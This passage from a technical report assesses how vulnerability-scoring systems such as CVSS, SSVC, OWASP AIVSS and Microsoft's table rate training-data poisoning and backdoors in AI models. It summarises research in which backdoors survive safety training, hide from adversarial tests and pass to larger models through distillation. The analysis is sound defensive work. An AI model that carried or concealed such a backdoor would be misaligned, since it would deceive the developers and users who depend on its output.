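| Withdraw the model | Little computing, but users lose the service | High for a model the developer hosts, low for one that people have downloaded |
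| Fine-tune it further | A tiny fraction of the original training | Uncertain, and hard to confirm without the trigger |
| Retrain it | Anything from a short fine-tuning run to a full pretraining run | High if the developer removes the poison and closes the route |

Withdrawing the model is the quickest remedy. If it runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off and restore an older version, provided that version doesn't have the vulnerability. The consequence is mostly lost business, but it is worse if a hospital or a power company depends on the service.

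Further fine-tuning takes much less computing than pretraining because it uses much less data. The computing needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. A model with 13 billion weights might be pretrained on 260 billion tokens, while 100,000 fine-tuning examples of 500 tokens each come to 50 million. Pretraining would therefore take about 5,200 times as much computing.

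The results of further training are much less dependable. Clean training weakened some backdoors in the experiments on quantity, but Microsoft cites Anthropic's work, in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors. Reese and colleagues add that adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught those models to recognise their triggers better, so the behaviour disappeared from tests but remained in the model. More specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that one of them, targeted latent adversarial training, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, though this doesn't guarantee that any particular model is clean.

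An owner who fine-tunes a model to repair it may activate a backdoor instead. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor whose trigger is fine-tuning.

The cost of retraining depends mostly on where the poison entered. In the contractor case, the employer can delete the worker's examples and repeat the fine-tuning from the pretrained model, which is fairly cheap if its records show who wrote what. In the hub case, a victim can download the genuine model instead of retraining. Retraining is most expensive in the web case because the poison entered during pretraining. The developer must find the bad pages and may then have to repeat that whole stage.

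### Copies and descendants

Withdrawing a downloadable model stops new downloads from its page, but it doesn't delete the copies people already have. Some of these people will never hear about the problem, and others may have uploaded the model again under a different name. A repository can at least find exact copies by their hash.

Derived models are harder to trace. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, but the backdoor may survive, as it did when Gu and colleagues retrained their US road-sign network on Swedish signs. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on image encoders, which are general-purpose components used in many other systems, and the backdoor carried over into several of those systems. They also describe an attack in which a small backdoored language model passed its backdoor to a larger model trained to imitate it, with success rates approaching 100%. The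 larger model may share no weights with the smaller one, so comparing their files would not reveal the connection. An investigator would need a record of which models helped to train which others.

A developer can end the exposure within hours by withdrawing a model that only it runs, but exposure to a popular open model may continue for years after people agree that the model is unsafe. A rating should therefore record whether the weights are downloadable and how many derived models are known.

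The model's past output can cause harm for longer still. In Banerjee and Aarne's invented scenario, the developer discovers the compromised coding assistant nine months after the attack begins. By then, banks, defence contractors and government agencies have installed software it wrote. Switching off the assistant doesn't repair that software, and its users end up rewriting years of work because they can't tell the sabotaged code from the rest.

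## Scoring poisoning and backdoors with CVSS

A CVSS score starts from a few multiple-choice answers about a flaw. The questions were written for ordinary computer systems, so anyone scoring a poisoning finding must first decide what "privileges" or "user interaction" means for a training run. More than one answer is often reasonable, and the choice can change the same attack's rating from Medium to Critical.

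FIRST, a US non-profit that helps computer security incident response teams, owns CVSS. Version 3.1, from 2019, has three groups of metrics. Base metrics describe the aspects of a vulnerability that stay the same over time and for every user of the flawed product. Temporal metrics cover aspects that change over time, such as whether attack code is public. Environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the score to its own circumstances. Suppliers usually publish only the base score, so most people see only that score.

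### Eight answers and a formula

The base score needs eight answers. Seven of them stand for a number, and the eighth, Scope, decides which version of the formula applies.

| Metric | What it describes | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
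| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62 or 0.68, High 0.27 or 0.5 |
| User Interaction | Whether somebody else has to take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | The damage of each kind | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

For privileges, the larger of the two numbers applies when the scope changes. In that case the equations, which NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* also sets out, are:

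ISS = 1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*)

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

Exploitability = 8.22 × Vector × Complexity × Privileges × Interaction

Base score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), up to a maximum of 10

ISS is the impact sub-score, and *C*, *I* and *A* are the numbers for confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the scope doesn't change, Impact is 6.42 × ISS and the factor of 1.08 is not applied. In both cases the score is rounded up to one decimal place.

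FIRST's working group set the constants by fitting the formula to real vulnerabilities. The group gave each vulnerability metric values and a severity level, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until scores and levels roughly agreed. They accepted a deviation of 0.5, so a combination of metric values that the group considered High may score anything from 6.6 to 9.3. Because the group fitted the formula to flaws in software, hardware and firmware, it would be partly luck if it also ranked poisoning attacks sensibly.

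### Translating the metrics to a training run

The rater first picks the vulnerable component, the part that has the flaw. In the web and contractor cases, this is the training pipeline. The hub case is less obvious because the repository works as intended and the altered model is the attacker's own product. The best candidate is probably the downloader's process for accepting models, which doesn't check who made them.

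Attack Vector is Network for the web case, since the crawler fetches the attacker's text over the internet. It is also Network for a contractor who submits examples online. The hub case would be Local under FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), which recommends that value when a victim has to download malicious content, because the same file could also arrive on a USB stick. Many raters would still choose Network for a file that anyone in the world can upload.

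Privileges Required covers access to the vulnerable system. Someone who comments on a blog has no access to the developer's files, and someone with a free repository account has no access to the downloader's, so the rating for both is None. The contractor's rating is Low, which FIRST defines as basic capabilities that normally affect only a user's own settings and files. This fits well because a data worker can normally change only their own examples. The metric doesn't cover how hard it was to get the job.

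User Interaction is harder to score. FIRST's definition includes cases where "a separate user (or user-initiated process)" has to take part. The developer's staff start the training run, so on a literal reading every data poisoning attack requires interaction. The argument for None is that the developer would have crawled the web and trained the model anyway, and nobody had to do anything special with the attacker's page. FIRST's example of required interaction is an administrator installing an application, which is much closer to somebody choosing and downloading a model from a hub. A score of None therefore seems better for the web and contractor cases, and Required for the hub case.

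High is the natural Attack Complexity rating for the web attacker, but Low is also defensible. The metric is High if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, and the web attacker can't control when crawlers visit or what filters remove. But FIRST tells raters to assume that the attacker knows the target's general configuration and default defences, and that the target is in whatever reasonable configuration the attack needs. A rater could take this to mean a pipeline that keeps comments and filters lightly. Posting comments is also easy to automate, and an attacker who posts enough of them might expect fairly repeatable success.

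Scope depends on who runs each component. A component that serves only one application belongs to that application's security scope, so a company that trains a model solely for its own product might have a single scope covering everything from its crawler to its chatbot. If other companies build products on the model, the damage reaches systems they control, and the scope changes. Harm to people who read the model's output doesn't change the scope by itself. In FIRST's example of an attack that crashes a web server, the scope stays unchanged because users are not components.

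The impact metrics describe damage to information and services. A backdoor mostly damages integrity, the trustworthiness of information. FIRST allows a High integrity rating even when an attacker can modify only some data, if the consequences are direct and serious, so a backdoor doesn't have to corrupt every answer to be rated High. Availability can stay at None while the model keeps running. FIRST scores a website the same way when an attacker alters its pages, because the site still works.

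### Three High scores

To compare the routes fairly, suppose that all three attacks plant the same backdoor, one that can seriously corrupt the output of other companies' products and leak a little information. That gives a changed scope, low confidentiality impact, high integrity impact and no availability impact. For the web case, the full set of answers in CVSS shorthand is AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:L/I:H/A:N, and the calculation is:

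ISS = 1 − (0.78 × 0.44 × 1) ≈ 0.657

Impact ≈ 4.72

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.22

Base score = 1.08 × (4.72 + 2.22) ≈ 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5

Only exploitability differs between the cases.

| | Web case | Hub case | Contractor case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity | High | Low | Low |
| Privileges Required | None | None | Low |
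| User Interaction | None | Required | None |
| Exploitability | 2.22 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Base score | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Rating | High | High | High |

The contractor case scores highest because the formula treats getting a low-level job as a fairly small obstacle. Needing low privileges cuts exploitability by a fifth, whereas high complexity cuts it by 43%. This reasonably reflects how easy the attack is for someone who already has the job. But the web case scores lowest, even though it could affect several developers at once and is the most expensive of the three to repair.

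The order isn't stable either. If the rater follows FIRST's advice on downloaded files and marks the hub case as Local, its score falls from 8.2 to 7.1, below the web case. If a training run counts as user interaction, the contractor case falls from 8.5 to 7.6. The web case moves even further when one judgement changes:

| Change to the web case | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | High |
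| Attack Complexity is Low | 9.3 | Critical |
| A training run counts as user interaction | 6.9 | Medium |
| Scope is Unchanged | 6.5 | Medium |
| Only a low integrity impact, as for a slight bias | 4.0 | Medium |

Changing only the attack complexity turns a High finding into a Critical one. Two careful people could easily disagree about that metric, and an organisation that fixes Critical flaws within days and High ones within weeks would treat the finding very differently. The labels are also imprecise, since FIRST accepts both 6.9 (Medium) and 9.3 (Critical) as scores for a combination of metric values that its experts considered High.

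The last row matters for published research. FIRST tells raters to limit the impact to a reasonable outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. Souly and colleagues showed that a trigger could make models produce gibberish. A rater who scored only that result might choose a low availability impact and no other impact, which also gives 4.0 because the formula weights the three kinds of damage equally. Raising the score to 7.5 means assuming that the same route could plant a more harmful behaviour.

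### No field for quantity

CVSS base metrics don't account for the number of poisoned samples, the poisoning rate or the size of the model. Suppose one web attack needs 6,300 comments and another needs 210,000, the two estimates from the section on quantity. Both depend on crawlers and filters, so both are rated high for attack complexity and score 7.5. Likewise, an attack that works only on models with 600 million parameters can get the same score as one that works on models a thousand times larger.

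A rater could use Attack Complexity as a substitute, choosing Low for attacks that need little poison and High for the rest. But the metric has only these two settings, and FIRST doesn't say how much poison separates them, so the rater would have to invent a threshold. A threshold of 10,000 comments, for example, would fall between the two estimates and give them different scores, 9.3 and 7.5.

The temporal metrics have a slightly better place for uncertainty about scale. One of them, Report Confidence, reflects how sure people are that a flaw exists and how well they understand it. If researchers demonstrate an attack on a small model and forecast that it also works on a large one, a rater could mark the claim about the large model as Reasonable instead of Confirmed. The temporal score is:

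Temporal score = Base score × Exploit Code Maturity × Remediation Level × Report Confidence

For the web case, with proof-of-concept code (0.94), no available fix (1) and reasonable confidence (0.96), the temporal score is 7.5 × 0.94 × 1 × 0.96 ≈ 6.77, which rounds up to 6.8 and lowers the rating from High to Medium. This openly records that the extrapolation is doubtful, although the temporal metrics together can lower a score by only about 20%.

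The difficulty of repair affects the score even less, because Remediation Level only ranges from 0.95 for an official fix to 1 for no fix. A backdoor that nobody can remove therefore scores at most about 5% more than an otherwise identical flaw with a complete patch. FIRST intended this metric to reflect falling urgency as fixes arrive, which makes sense for software, where a patch normally arrives eventually. The metric doesn't distinguish a repair that takes an afternoon of fine-tuning from one that takes months of pretraining.

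### A maximum score for gradient descent

Spring and colleagues had some of the same difficulties when they scored VU#425163, CERT/CC's note on gradient descent. The note covers attacks on finished models, so their score isn't for poisoning. But they had to apply CVSS to a weakness in how models learn, and they explained each answer.

They rated the attack vector as Network because an attacker could plausibly force a misclassification remotely, and attack complexity as low because software can automate the attack. They rated both privileges required and user interaction as none, since the attacker might be able to submit inputs without an account or anyone's help. They marked the scope as changed because misleading a model can alter the behaviour of the car or robot that contains it. They rated the integrity impact as high because the attack makes the model's output wrong.

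The availability rating is based on the case of the Tesla that changed lanes. In a reasonable worst case the car could crash, so availability is also rated High. Even with confidentiality rated None, the formula gives 10.4, which is capped at 10.0.

The availability answer raises the score considerably, since the same vector scores 8.6 without it. It is also the most debatable answer, because people mainly fear injury in a car crash, and version 3.1 has no base metric for injury. Availability measures whether a service keeps working. A crashed car has stopped working, but the metric is poorly suited to accounting for a death.

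Spring and colleagues thought that 10.0 was probably not a reasonable score, or at least that it was inconsistent with the scores for other flaws. They couldn't tell whether the flaw was exceptionally bad or CVSS was unsuitable, but they suspected CVSS, because people had already complained that it worked poorly for industrial control systems, medical devices and robots. They also found the instruction to consider the "reasonable worst case" of limited help for an algorithm, because gradient descent trains both photo sorters and driving systems, and the worst of these uses sets the score for all of them.

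A trained model has a narrower range of uses, but Spring and colleagues expected the same reasoning to give most flaws in trained models a score above 9.0. If they were right, the scores would be of little use to a security team, since most flaws would be rated Critical. The three test cases score lower partly because each involves a specific route into the pipeline, and every route has some obstacle. If raters scored susceptibility to poisoning without specifying a route, they would be more likely to assume the easiest one.

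They qualified their criticism by writing that it wasn't clear that machine learning fitted CVSS any worse than medical devices did. A poor fit may therefore be a reason to interpret the scores cautiously, as hospitals presumably have to, rather than abandon them.

### Fifty-six attacks and three automated raters

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) ran a larger test in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs*. They collected 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, and rated them with CVSS and three other systems. One type was poisoning, trojan and backdoor attacks, and the others included jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to copy a model.

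Mansour Bahar and Wazan estimated that experts would need months or years to rate so many attacks by hand, so they used three AI systems instead: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2-90b and Perplexity AI. Each system rated every attack separately, and the two researchers averaged the ratings and checked the reasoning themselves.

For the multiple-choice metrics in CVSS, they measured variation by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

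*p*ᵢ is the share of attacks that received answer *i*. The entropy is zero if every attack receives the same answer, and one bit if the attacks split evenly between two answers. In the three test cases, Attack Vector has an entropy of zero because all three are rated Network, and Attack Complexity has an entropy of 0.92 bits.

The ratings varied little between attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the metrics are inadequate for attacks on language models, especially metrics with a fixed set of answers, like those in CVSS. They called for more flexible metrics.

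The conclusion may well be true, but low variation is weak evidence for it. The sample could also explain the low variation. Many attacks on language models consist of sending text to an online service from an ordinary account, so a correct rater would give them nearly identical answers for Attack Vector and Privileges Required. Fifty-six remotely exploitable flaws in web servers would also score alike, but that wouldn't prove that CVSS can't rate web server flaws.

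The raters are another possible cause. When it is unclear how "privileges" applies to a jailbreak, a language model may give the same default answer every time, and averaging three raters smooths out some of the remaining differences. Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested their method on nine ordinary software flaws that already had official ratings, and it reproduced seven of the nine CVSS vectors exactly. One of the two errors was serious. For CVE-2019-9042, the AI raters answered that an attacker needs no privileges, where the official answer was High, which raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8. With SSVC, they matched all the official answers for only one of the nine flaws.

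Even the seven matches are hard to interpret. All nine flaws dated from 2019 or earlier, so their official scores had probably been online for years when developers trained the three AI systems, and the systems may have reproduced some of those scores from their training data. They couldn't have done this for the 56 attacks, which had no official scores. The human reviewers also checked the systems' reasoning after the ratings were made, so they may have accepted ratings that they wouldn't have chosen on their own.

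High variation wouldn't have shown that CVSS works either, because answers picked at random would come close to the maximum entropy and produce worthless scores. A better test would be to have security experts rank the attacks by severity without using CVSS, and compare their ranking with the one the scores give. Researchers could also have the same three AI systems rate 56 ordinary software flaws, to see how much the answers vary when the metrics are known to fit.

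### What version 4.0 adds

FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023 and abandoned the single formula. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) describes how its working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets of similar severity, asked experts to compare the sets, and put them in order. A lookup table gives each set a score, and a small adjustment separates the combinations within each set.

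Several changes in CVSS version 4.0 make it better suited to training-time attacks. It splits the old Attack Complexity metric in two. The new Attack Complexity covers only security measures that the attacker must get around, and FIRST states that it doesn't relate to the time or number of attempts an attack takes. Attack Requirements covers conditions that arise naturally from how a system runs, such as a race between two processes that the attacker wins only occasionally.

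In the web case, waiting for a crawler and getting past a quality filter belong under Attack Requirements, because the developer didn't put either in place to stop attackers. A filter that looks for poison would belong under Attack Complexity. This removes much of the doubt about the web case, since the unpredictability of the crawl now has its own field. But that field has only two values, None and Present, so an attack that needs 6,300 comments gets the same value as one that needs 210,000.

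The rules on privileges are also clearer. An account that anyone can create generally doesn't count as a privilege, so an attacker who posts blog comments or uploads to a model repository through such an account generally needs none. User interaction now counts as Passive when someone merely uses a system that already contains the attacker's material, and as Active when they do something specific and deliberate, such as importing a file. Choosing a model from a hub and loading it seems to be Active.

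Version 4.0 also replaces Scope with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and for subsequent systems, which are the other systems affected by the vulnerability. A rater can now score the corruption of a poisoned model's weights separately from the harm to products that use them. An agent that can make payments might have a high integrity impact on subsequent systems, while a chatbot that only produces text for people to read might have none. Raters still need some judgement to decide where the vulnerable system ends, because a model that serves only one product counts as part of the same system as that product.

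These changes don't separate the test cases very well. If all three again have the same impacts, the hub and contractor cases fall into the same one of the 270 sets, because version 4.0 groups attacks that need a victim's help with those that need low privileges. Their scores can then differ only through the small adjustment within the set. The web case goes into a different set because it needs neither help nor privileges but depends on conditions such as the timing of a crawl.

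Some of the additions to CVSS that look most useful for rating poisoning do not affect the score. FIRST put them in a new Supplemental group, which suppliers may fill in and customers may use however they like.

| Addition in version 4.0 | What it could record about poisoning | Changes the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Requirements | Dependence on crawlers and ordinary filters | Yes |
| Passive or Active interaction | Whether someone must choose the poisoned model | Yes |
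| Impact on subsequent systems | Damage to products that use the model | Yes |
| Safety, set by the customer | Risk of serious injury in that customer's use | Yes |
| Safety, set by the supplier | Risk of serious injury in general | No |
| Recovery | Whether service returns after an attack | No |
| Value Density | How much the attacker gains control of at once | No |
| Vulnerability Response Effort | How hard it is for customers to respond | No |

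Value Density is the closest of these to exposure. It is Diffuse for an attack on one person's email program and Concentrated for an attack on a central email server. A poisoned model that millions of people use through one company would therefore be Concentrated, while an obscure poisoned model that someone downloaded to their laptop would be Diffuse.

Recovery fits less well because FIRST defines it in terms of a service's performance and availability. A backdoored model usually keeps working, so there may be no interruption to recover from. A rater could score a model downloaded and used unmodified as Irrecoverable because its user can't retrain it, or could leave the field blank with equal justification.

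Response Effort comes closer to measuring how much work a repair takes, but FIRST tells suppliers to consider the quickest available response. For a poisoned model, that is often reverting to an older version, which may take little work even if properly replacing the model takes months of pretraining. If every older version has the same backdoor, the effort is High.

Version 4.0 gives repair less influence on the score than version 3.1 did. It keeps only one of the three temporal metrics, now called Exploit Maturity, and drops Remediation Level and Report Confidence. As a result, a fix no longer lowers a flaw's score by 5%, and raters no longer have a field where they can mark down a forecast about larger models.

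### Leaving context to the user

Supporters of CVSS can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the base score measures severity, and that FIRST warns against using it alone to assess risk. The 2019 guide made this warning more prominent because people were using the score this way, and FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) repeats it. On this view, a base score can leave out how a hospital or bank uses a model without being flawed, because the hospital or bank should add that information itself.

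The environmental metrics can change a score substantially when people use them. Suppose the carmaker and the photo archive from the first section both download the poisoned road-sign detector, and keep the hub case's answers and base score of 8.2. The carmaker sets its integrity requirement to High because a misread sign could be catastrophic for its customers, which multiplies the integrity number by 1.5. The archive sets its requirement to Low, which halves the number. Under version 3.1, the flaw then scores 9.7 (Critical) for the carmaker and 6.4 (Medium) for the archive, which agrees with common sense.

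Limits on what a system may do can also affect the score. If a company caps the payments its agent can make, it can lower the integrity impact from High to Low for its own systems, which reduces the hub case from 8.2 to 6.1. CVSS can therefore account for authority, one of the two inputs that a rating of harm needs, but not for exposure, the other. FIRST lists the number of customers affected, the money lost and the threat to life or property among the factors that organisations may consider outside CVSS. Version 4.0 has since given customers the option to include serious injury.

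The defence works less well for facts about training. The poison count a model requires is the same for all its users, so it looks like a base property by FIRST's definition, yet the base group has no field for it. The inclusion probability varies between developers and could count as environmental. But a company that rents access to a language model can't see how the developer filtered the training data, so it has no basis for changing the attack complexity value. The developer has that information but in most cases will publish only a base score.

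Many organisations also act on the base score alone, despite FIRST's advice. Spring and colleagues note that people often rely heavily on the score when setting priorities. According to FIRST's 2019 guide, merchants that process payment cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. Even the mildest version of the web case above reaches 4.0, so a merchant couldn't pass by arguing that the bias was slight. The NVD doesn't help, since it publishes only base scores.

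### Fewer scores from NIST

For years, an organisation that distrusted a supplier's base score could compare it with one from the NVD. In April 2026 NIST, which runs the database, announced that it would stop trying to score every CVE entry. It would add details such as severity scores and product lists only to entries that meet criteria aimed at flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact (NIST, 2026). Other entries still appear in the database, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule them for immediate analysis.

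The cause was growth in submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST processed almost 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still couldn't keep up. NIST also moved its backlog of entries from before March 2026 into the unscheduled category.

NIST no longer routinely produces its own score when the organisation that submitted the CVE entry has already supplied one. This matters more for poisoning than for most software flaws, because the score depends heavily on how the rater interprets a few metrics. A developer that assigns the CVE ID for its own poisoned model can choose high attack complexity and unchanged scope, publish a Medium score, and cite FIRST's text to defend both choices. A user who thinks the score is too low can email NIST to request a separate one,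 and NIST will consider the request as resources allow.

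## Decision trees and scales made for AI

A security team that doubts that CVSS can rate AI flaws can choose from several other methods, but their ratings for poisoning differ. Two start it at or near their highest rating, while another rates it fairly low. This is mainly because some methods give the most weight to the harm, some to what the deployed system can do, and some to what the attacker needs.

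### When to act

SSVC ends in one of four outcomes: defer, scheduled (fix the flaw in the next planned update), out-of-cycle (fix it sooner) and immediate. In the standard tree for organisations that run software, users assess whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and what harm would follow.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, a draft version for AI agents, keeps the four outcomes but has only three questions. Its decision table is complete, but its introduction is still a placeholder.

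| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | None known; public proof of concept; active |
| Agentic impact level | Copilot (a constrained assistant that can't run code); specialist (autonomous within one field); prime mover (broadly autonomous and able to direct other systems) |
| Systemic impact | Contained; significant (a major business function); critical (public safety or the organisation's survival) |

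The answers can combine in 27 ways. One combination leads to defer, seven to scheduled, 11 to out-of-cycle and eight to immediate.

Suppose that, in the hub case, a company downloads the altered weights and uses them in an agent that pays its suppliers. The agent is a specialist, and the systemic impact is significant. If the company knows only that attackers could upload such a model, the exploitation answer is "public proof of concept", which includes any flaw with a well-known method of exploitation, and the outcome is "out-of-cycle". If credible public reports then show that attackers are using this backdoor, the answer becomes "active" and the outcome becomes "immediate".

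For a photo archive whose model only suggests captions, the closest answers are "copilot" and "contained". The outcome is "scheduled" before the reports and "out-of-cycle" after them. This seems sensible, although an archive might reasonably take longer to replace a model that only mislabels photographs.

Changing the exploitation answer from "public proof of concept" to "active" makes the outcome more urgent in eight of the nine possible deployments, whereas changing it from "none" to "public proof of concept" does so in only three. For a backdoor with a secret trigger, exploitation is the hardest question to answer, because the attacker may use the backdoor for months without leaving any sign that the model was at fault. CERT/CC defines "active" by the evidence available, so a user who follows the definitions correctly could act too slowly.

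None of the three questions covers the attacker's access. If the same payment agent could be poisoned through web pages, a downloaded model or a contractor's examples, and each method is well known, the outcome is out-of-cycle in all three cases. The outcomes also don't reflect how much work a repair takes, which differs greatly between the downloaded-model and web cases.

More vulnerability records may soon include SSVC answers. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a six-month trial for AI companies whose models find software flaws faster than the program's existing processes can handle. The program recommends that participants have a language model attempt an SSVC analysis "where practical". This recommendation applies only to them, and the program notes that organisations assigning CVE IDs don't commonly provide such analysis.

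Readers would still have to answer the questions about their own agents. The quality of automated answers is also uncertain, because the AI raters that Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested in 2024 did badly on SSVC, but today's much stronger models would probably do better.

### Who is harmed

Microsoft rates AI flaws with a table of its own. Microsoft (2023) announced model poisoning and data poisoning as new types of vulnerability, and by November 2024 the table had a single row for both. The row covers tampering with a model's architecture, training code, training data or hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). It has two possible ratings:

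- Critical, if the model makes decisions that affect other users or generates content shown directly to them
- Low, if its decisions affect only the attacker, or only the attacker sees its content

Microsoft says it also considers ease of exploitation, but the table doesn't show how much a difficult attack would lower the rating. The company's own analysts may apply this factor consistently, but an outsider can't reproduce their rating.

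Nearly every commercial model serves people other than the attacker, so nearly every poisoning finding would start at Critical. The poisoning row has no intermediate levels, although Microsoft uses two, Moderate and Important, for other AI flaws. A slight bias in a shopping assistant would start at the same level as a backdoor that diverts a company's payments.

The table is much more lenient about manipulation after training. If an attacker uses prompt injection only to influence a model's output, without stealing data or taking privileged actions, Microsoft classes this as a content-related issue and assesses it separately. If the attacker does the same by poisoning the model, and other users see the output, the rating is Critical. The difference is defensible because a poisoned model can mislead many people until somebody replaces it, while an injected instruction often affects a single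 conversation. But the table doesn't account for how many other users the poisoned model has.

The hub case may fall partly outside this row, because Microsoft applies its older definition of tampering when someone directly modifies the weights after training. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning would arguably come under a different definition from the same backdoor planted by editing the finished model, even though the victim can't tell the two files apart.

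Bugcrowd has an even simpler method. The company runs a platform where organisations pay outside hackers to report flaws, and its taxonomy gives each type of flaw a priority, with P1 the most urgent. Bugcrowd (2023) announced the first categories for language models in December 2023, in version 1.12. For that version, Bugcrowd's *Defining and Prioritizing AI Vulnerabilities for Security Testing* lists training data poisoning and prompt injection as P1, and giving a model excessive permissions as P2. The taxonomy has changed since then, and Bugcrowd's *Changelogs* (2026) include version 1.18, from March 2026, so P1 is best read as the original rating for training data poisoning.

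The rater supplies only the category. This suits a bounty platform like Bugcrowd, where hackers want to know roughly what a report is worth before they start work. But the poisoning category is very broad, covering any case where an attacker's input or prompts influence the model for nefarious purposes. Both a chatbot that learns insults from its users and a backdoored medical model would qualify. The same release marks prompts that make an application unusable as "Varies", and that label would have been more accurate for poisoning too.

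### What the deployed system can do

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, has a scoring system that is also called AIVSS. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March. This AIVSS gives a score from 0 to 10, whereas the CERT/CC draft gives an action. OWASP is also working with partners on an SSVC method for AI agents, which it intends people to use with AIVSS.

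The score starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and adds points for what the agent can do:

Uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*B* + Uplift) × *M*

*B* is the base score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1:

- autonomy, access to tools, and control through ordinary language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictability, and how hard its decisions are to trace
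- memory between sessions, and the ability to change identity
- work with other agents, and the ability to modify itself

*T* is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if there is a proof of concept and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 if existing safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

For example, a backdoor might have a base score of 6.0 and a public proof of concept. In a simple chatbot with *F* = 2, the uplift is 4 × 0.2 × 0.97 ≈ 0.8, and the final score is 6.8. In a payment agent with *F* = 7, the uplift is about 2.7 and the final score is 8.7. The same backdoor rightly scores higher in the payment agent, which has more authority.

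It is less clear how to score a limit on that authority. In the payment example from the section on harm, a $100 cap reduced the loss by 99%. A rater could treat the cap only as narrower access to tools, which lowers *F* to 6.5 and the score only slightly, to 8.5. Another rater might also count it as a strong safeguard, which lowers the score to 5.7 but counts the cap twice.

None of the ten factors responds to training-time access. The factor called persistence is about an agent's memory, and doesn't measure whether a backdoor survives further training. Self-modification concerns an agent that changes its own code, prompts or tools, and not an outsider who changes its weights. How the poison got in can affect the score only through the CVSS base, and the formula then shrinks that effect. If *k* = (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*, the score before safeguards is:

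10*k* + (1 − *k*) × *B*

For the payment agent, *k* is about 0.68, so a two-point gap between base scores shrinks to about 0.6. An easy attack with a base score of 8.0 ends at 9.4, and a harder one with a base score of 6.0 ends at 8.7. OWASP tells users to rank flaws by the final score because its order can differ from the CVSS order, but this happens only when *F*, *T* or *M* differs between the flaws. If two poisoning routes into the same agent are equally well documented and face the same safeguards, they will always stay in the CVSS order.

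The formula also pushes most results towards the top of the scale. In eight of the worked examples in OWASP's document, base scores between 5.8 and 9.4 become final scores between 8.9 and 10.0. In one of these, which resembles poisoning, a disgruntled employee corrupts the database that a public relations agent consults, and the score rises from 5.8 to 8.9. But the agent consults the database while it is running, so correcting the database is much easier than repairing a model's weights. The document also lists poisoned training data as one of several ways to manipulate an agent's goals.

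OWASP sets *T* almost as high for a proof of concept as for real attacks because attacks on agents are often just text, which anyone can copy. This argument is good for prompt injection but much weaker for poisoning, because a real attacker must also get the poison into the training set. The two systems called AIVSS treat this evidence very differently. For the payment agent, confirmed attacks raise OWASP's score from 8.7 to 8.8, but move the outcome in CERT/CC's table from out-of-cycle to immediate.

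Some of the constants are also provisional. OWASP chose the minimum of 0.67 for *M* by consensus among its designers and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their safeguards work.

### What the attacker needs

Two methods from Ben-Gurion University do take access to training data into account. The earlier one, from *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021), uses weights derived from pairwise comparisons by experts.

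An expert compares two capabilities, such as access to the training data and access to a similar public dataset, judges which is harder for an attacker to obtain, and rates the difference on a nine-level scale. People find this easier than ranking a long list, but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 190 for twenty items. Sorting the items into four groups of five reduces this to 40 comparisons within the groups and six between them. Bitton and colleagues arranged their attributes in such a hierarchy, under four headings: attacker model (the attacker's access and knowledge), attack complexity, impact and performance.

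The comparisons are then converted into weights. If A is twice as hard to obtain as B, and B is three times as hard as C, then A should be six times as hard as C, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An expert who called A and C equally hard would be inconsistent. Each expert was asked to revise their answers until their measured inconsistency was below a standard limit. An attack's severity score is a weighted average over its attributes, where difficult requirements lower the score and impact and success rate raise it.

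Eight experts in security and adversarial machine learning took part. Their rankings had a Kendall's *W* of 0.75, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. With eight people, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.71 between pairs of rankings, which is fairly strong.

The experts gave the attacker model more weight than impact or success rate. The most severe attacks were therefore those that require only sending inputs to a model and seeing its outputs. Poisoning scored relatively low despite its impact, which Bitton and colleagues attribute to the need for write access to the training set.

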